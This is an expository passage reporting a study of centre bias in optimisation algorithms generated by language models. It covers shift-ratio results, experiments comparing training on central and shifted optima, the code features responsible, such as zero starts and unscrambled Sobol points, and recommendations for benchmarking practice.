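Xu and colleagues applied Kůdela's shift-ratio test to 329 published optimisers written by language models and, for comparison, to 330 human-designed optimisers from two Python libraries. They used 5 and 10 variables, 2,000 evaluations per variable and 30 runs, and kept Kůdela's threshold of 10. Some programs gave no valid result, so the totals below are slightly smaller.

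| Collection | Flagged with 5 variables | Flagged with 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 6 of 312 (1.9%) | 5 of 276 (1.8%) |
| Human-designed | 149 of 325 (45.8%) | 154 of 324 (47.5%) |
| Bayesian optimisers written by language models, 100 evaluations | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | Not tested |

Most of the six flagged programs in the first row are mild cases. Three score between 10 and 12, and only two score above 100. The median for the flagged human-designed methods is about 7,000. But the two flagged Bayesian optimisers score 172,000 and 299,000.

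These figures do not show that language models design less biased optimisers than people do, because the two collections were assembled differently. A search selected nearly all the machine-written programs by benchmark score, and most of those benchmarks have their optima away from the centre, so it would usually have rejected a program that relied on a central optimum. The human-designed methods are whatever the libraries contained, with default settings, and many of their designers tested them on functions with central optima. A fairer comparison would use the language models' unselected first drafts, or human-designed methods that had done well on shifted functions.

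The programs are also not independent of each other, since BLADE's runs produced 249 of the 312 and many share code. The human-designed collection contains several variants of some methods, but counting each basic method once hardly changes the collection's rate, which is then 46.4 per cent with five variables.

The BIAS toolbox gave very different results. It found structural bias in 290 of 310 machine-written programs when they were run on random function values in five variables. Most of this was bias towards the bounds. About 70 per cent of the flagged programs left more than 5 per cent of their final coordinates exactly on a bound, which is typical of clipping. Only 19 programs concentrated their points in the middle of the box. The toolbox also flagged particle swarm optimisation and two other methods that pass the shift-ratio test.

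### Training on central and shifted optima

To test whether the benchmark causes the bias, Xu and colleagues ran LLaMEA 40 times with a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Each run produced 200 candidate programs and kept the best five at every stage. The training functions were the classic thirteen without Schwefel 2.26, with five variables and 10,000 evaluations.

In 20 of the runs, the functions kept their usual optima, which lie at or very near the centre. In the other 20, which used the same prompts, every test of every candidate applied a new random shift that put the optimum anywhere between −4 and 4 in each variable.

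A program that evaluates only the midpoint has zero error on seven of the twelve centred functions, so it gets the full score of 1 on each of those seven. With partial credit on the other five, it would average roughly 0.74. The final programs from the centred runs averaged only 0.61 on new runs of the same functions. Most of them did worse than this program, which does no searching, so 200 attempts by this model were often not enough to find the shortcut.

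Some runs produced programs that exploited the central optimum. With 10 variables, the shift-ratio test flagged 5 of the 20 final programs from the centred runs and none of the 20 from the shifted runs. With 5 variables, it flagged 3 of the 20 from the centred runs and none of the 19 from the shifted runs that gave a valid result; one result was invalid.

These counts are suggestive but weak evidence. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 0 would occur with probability 0.047. Xu and colleagues planned two such comparisons, one for each number of variables, and correcting for this raises the probability to 0.094. For the comparison with five variables, the probability is 0.23. They also started with five runs per group and extended the experiment to 20 after looking at the results, which makes the probabilities less reliable. They describe the findings as exploratory.

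A finer measure shows a clearer difference. Xu and colleagues ran every final program on new instances, both centred and shifted, and compared the scores:

| Average score | Trained on central optima | Trained on shifted optima |
|---|---|---|
| New runs with central optima | 0.612 | 0.559 |
| New runs with shifted optima | 0.520 | 0.554 |
| Loss when the optima move | 0.092 | 0.005 |

A few programs account for most of the loss in the first group. Four lost between 0.30 and 0.36, and three lost between 0.09 and 0.17, while no program from the shifted runs lost more than 0.05. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), although Xu and colleagues chose the test after seeing the data.

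The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on shifted functions. Training on functions with central optima therefore made the benchmark scores misleading, but the experiment does not show that it produced worse optimisers on average.

### When biased code appeared and whether it lasted

Xu and colleagues also tested all 497 programs that had at some point been the best in their run. These included a biased program in 6 of the 20 centred runs and 3 of the 20 shifted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model evidently writes biased code even when the benchmark does not reward bias. It may have learned to do so from existing optimisers, since nearly half of those in the two libraries are biased.

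The shifted and centred runs differed more in how long biased programs kept the lead. In all three shifted runs, an unbiased program replaced the biased one within a few generations. In the centred runs, five of the six biased programs, or their biased successors, led until the end. When a biased program first took the lead in a centred run, the score typically rose by 0.18, a large gap for later unbiased programs to close.

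The difference between five of six and none of three has a p-value of 0.048, but it rests on only nine cases. If one of the five had been replaced, the p-value would have been about 0.17.

The counts also do not measure how often the language model writes biased code, because Xu and colleagues tested only programs that had scored best so far, and each new proposal depended on earlier code and scores. They suggest scoring one fixed pool of candidates on both sets of functions, which would separate any bias in the model's proposals from the effect of selection.

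The experiment also changed two things at once, because the shifted runs placed the optima away from the centre and moved them between tests. A third group of runs, each with one fixed shift throughout, would show whether moving the optima matters. In that group, selection might favour algorithms biased towards the fixed location instead of the centre, which a test for centre bias would not detect.

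One small language model wrote all the programs in the experiment, and most of the published programs came from models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models may make fewer accidental errors but may also be better at finding whatever raises a benchmark score.

### The code responsible

Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) argue in *From Performance to Understanding* that current methods rarely reveal why a generated algorithm works or which of its components matter. Xu and colleagues investigated this for ten biased programs, five from their own centred runs and five published ones. They changed one suspect piece of code at a time and repeated the shift-ratio test with the same random numbers. In every program, a single change greatly reduced the score. The scores ranged from 22 to 299,202 before these changes and from 0.8 to 2.1 after them.

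Six programs put a starting point at zero in every coordinate. In some, this point was the initial mean of CMA-ES, and in one it was a single member of a particle swarm. On a function whose optimum is at zero, such a program has a starting point at the optimum before it begins to search.

A Sobol sequence is a list of points that fills a box more evenly than random points do. Without scrambling, its first point is a corner of the box and its second is the exact centre. Scrambling randomises the points while keeping them evenly spread. Two Bayesian optimisers used unscrambled sequences, so they evaluated the centre almost immediately. One of them also started its search region at the origin, and changing either feature removed the flag.

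**A velocity limit of half the box width.** Particle swarm programs often limit how far a particle can move in one step. In a box from −5 to 5, one program set this limit to 5. A particle at the upper bound that moves inwards at full speed then lands at

$$5-5=0$$

which is exactly the centre. If this happens in every coordinate at once, the particle hits the optimum. A limit of 4.7 makes it land at 0.3 instead, and this change reduced the program's shift ratio from 986 to 1.7.

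**Bugs that put points at the origin.** One genetic algorithm created its new population as a table of zeros and never filled in some rows, so those members stayed at the origin. When a particle swarm optimiser restarted, it reset the best known position to zero and then copied that position into the swarm. Programmers commonly use zero as a placeholder, so such bugs tend to put points at the origin, which improves scores on benchmarks with central optima.

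These faults are incidental details that a programmer can change in a line or two, whereas the grey wolf optimiser's bias comes from its central formula. They are also hard to identify by reading the code. In one swarm, the cause was the faulty restart, but the swarm also made random moves in proportion to a particle's distance from zero, which looks like a classic origin bias. Making the size of those moves constant left the swarm's shift ratio above 30.

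### What the repairs cost

Removing a bias is worthwhile only if the optimiser still works on other problems. Xu and colleagues compared the five programs from their centred runs before and after repair, using the same instances. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Program and repair | Shift ratio | Score with central optima | Score with shifted optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm: fill the empty rows | 3,120 → 1.1 | 0.796 → 0.442 | 0.434 → 0.441 |
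| Particle swarm: velocity limit 5 → 4.7 | 986 → 1.7 | 0.738 → 0.416 | 0.388 → 0.394 |
| Same swarm: velocity limit 5 → 1 | 986 → 1.1 | 0.738 → 0.531 | 0.388 → 0.508 |
| Second swarm: move the particle at the origin | 4,347 → 2.1 | 0.911 → 0.737 | 0.575 → 0.552 |
| Second swarm: change all three suspect lines | 4,347 → 1.1 | 0.911 → 0.640 | 0.575 → 0.595 |
| Third swarm: restart from a random point | 29.4 → 1.6 | 0.674 → 0.616 | 0.587 → 0.573 |
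| CMA-ES: start at a random point | 22.0 → 1.3 | 0.668 → 0.300 | 0.496 → 0.231 |

The clearest example of a shortcut with no general value is the genetic algorithm's bug, which nearly doubled the program's score on centred functions but made no detectable difference on shifted ones. The first swarm's velocity limit was similar, and reducing it to 1 made the program considerably better on shifted functions. Selection on centred functions had therefore kept a setting that was poor for general use. The third swarm's loss of 0.014 on shifted functions was about the smallest difference the experiment could detect.

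CMA-ES is the exception. Its score on shifted functions fell from 0.50 to 0.23 when its central start was replaced with a random one, so starting at the centre helped even when the optimum was elsewhere. Xu and colleagues conclude that code should be judged by whether it still helps when the optimum moves, not by whether it refers to the centre. The size of the loss is surprising, because a good version of CMA-ES should have time to recover from a random start in 10,000 evaluations with only five variables. This program probably adapts its search poorly.

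An algorithm can pass the shift-ratio test and still benefit from central optima. After Xu and colleagues moved the second swarm's particle away from the origin, the swarm's ratio was 2.1, but it still scored 0.19 higher on centred functions than on shifted ones. Most of its other particles still started near the origin, which helped it find central optima sooner. The shift ratio compares only final errors, so it can miss an advantage in speed. Another swarm had a ratio of 6.6, also below the threshold, yet its score fell by 0.30 when the optima moved. It had the same velocity limit of 5, and changing that limit to 4.7 reduced the drop to 0.02.

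Xu and colleagues did not measure how much the repairs reduced the performance of the five published programs. For the two Bayesian optimisers, they suggest that evaluating the centre early may simply be a good first guess, as it was for CMA-ES.

### Recommendations and guidelines

Xu and colleagues recommend training on functions with randomly shifted optima and drawing new shifts for every run. In their experiment, no final program trained this way was flagged. They also want authors to report, for every optimiser they propose, either a shift ratio or a score on shifted functions not used in training. The BIAS toolbox is not enough for this purpose because it also flags the very common bias towards the bounds.

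They advise authors to check generated code for starts at the origin, unscrambled Sobol points and velocity limits of half the box width. When a program exploits a particular function, they advise authors to report the result rather than drop the function. Li and colleagues dropped f9 and f19, which made the final comparison fairer, but a reader who sees only that comparison would not learn that the program samples near the origin.

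Guidelines for benchmarking machine-designed algorithms, which van Stein, Liu and others released in November 2026, also cover invariance tests. According to Xu and colleagues, the guidelines place these tests, including those with shifted functions, at their lowest level of adoption, meaning that researchers rarely run them. They also warn that the search process may bias the generated algorithms towards the forms of the problems it used, and note that no study had explicitly tested this. They do not discuss centre or origin bias.

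The experiment by Xu and colleagues begins to fill that gap, but only for the location of the optimum. They did not rotate any of their training functions, even in the shifted runs, so selection could still have favoured programs that search one variable at a time. The shift-ratio test cannot detect this bias, and testing for it would require repeating the experiment with random rotations.
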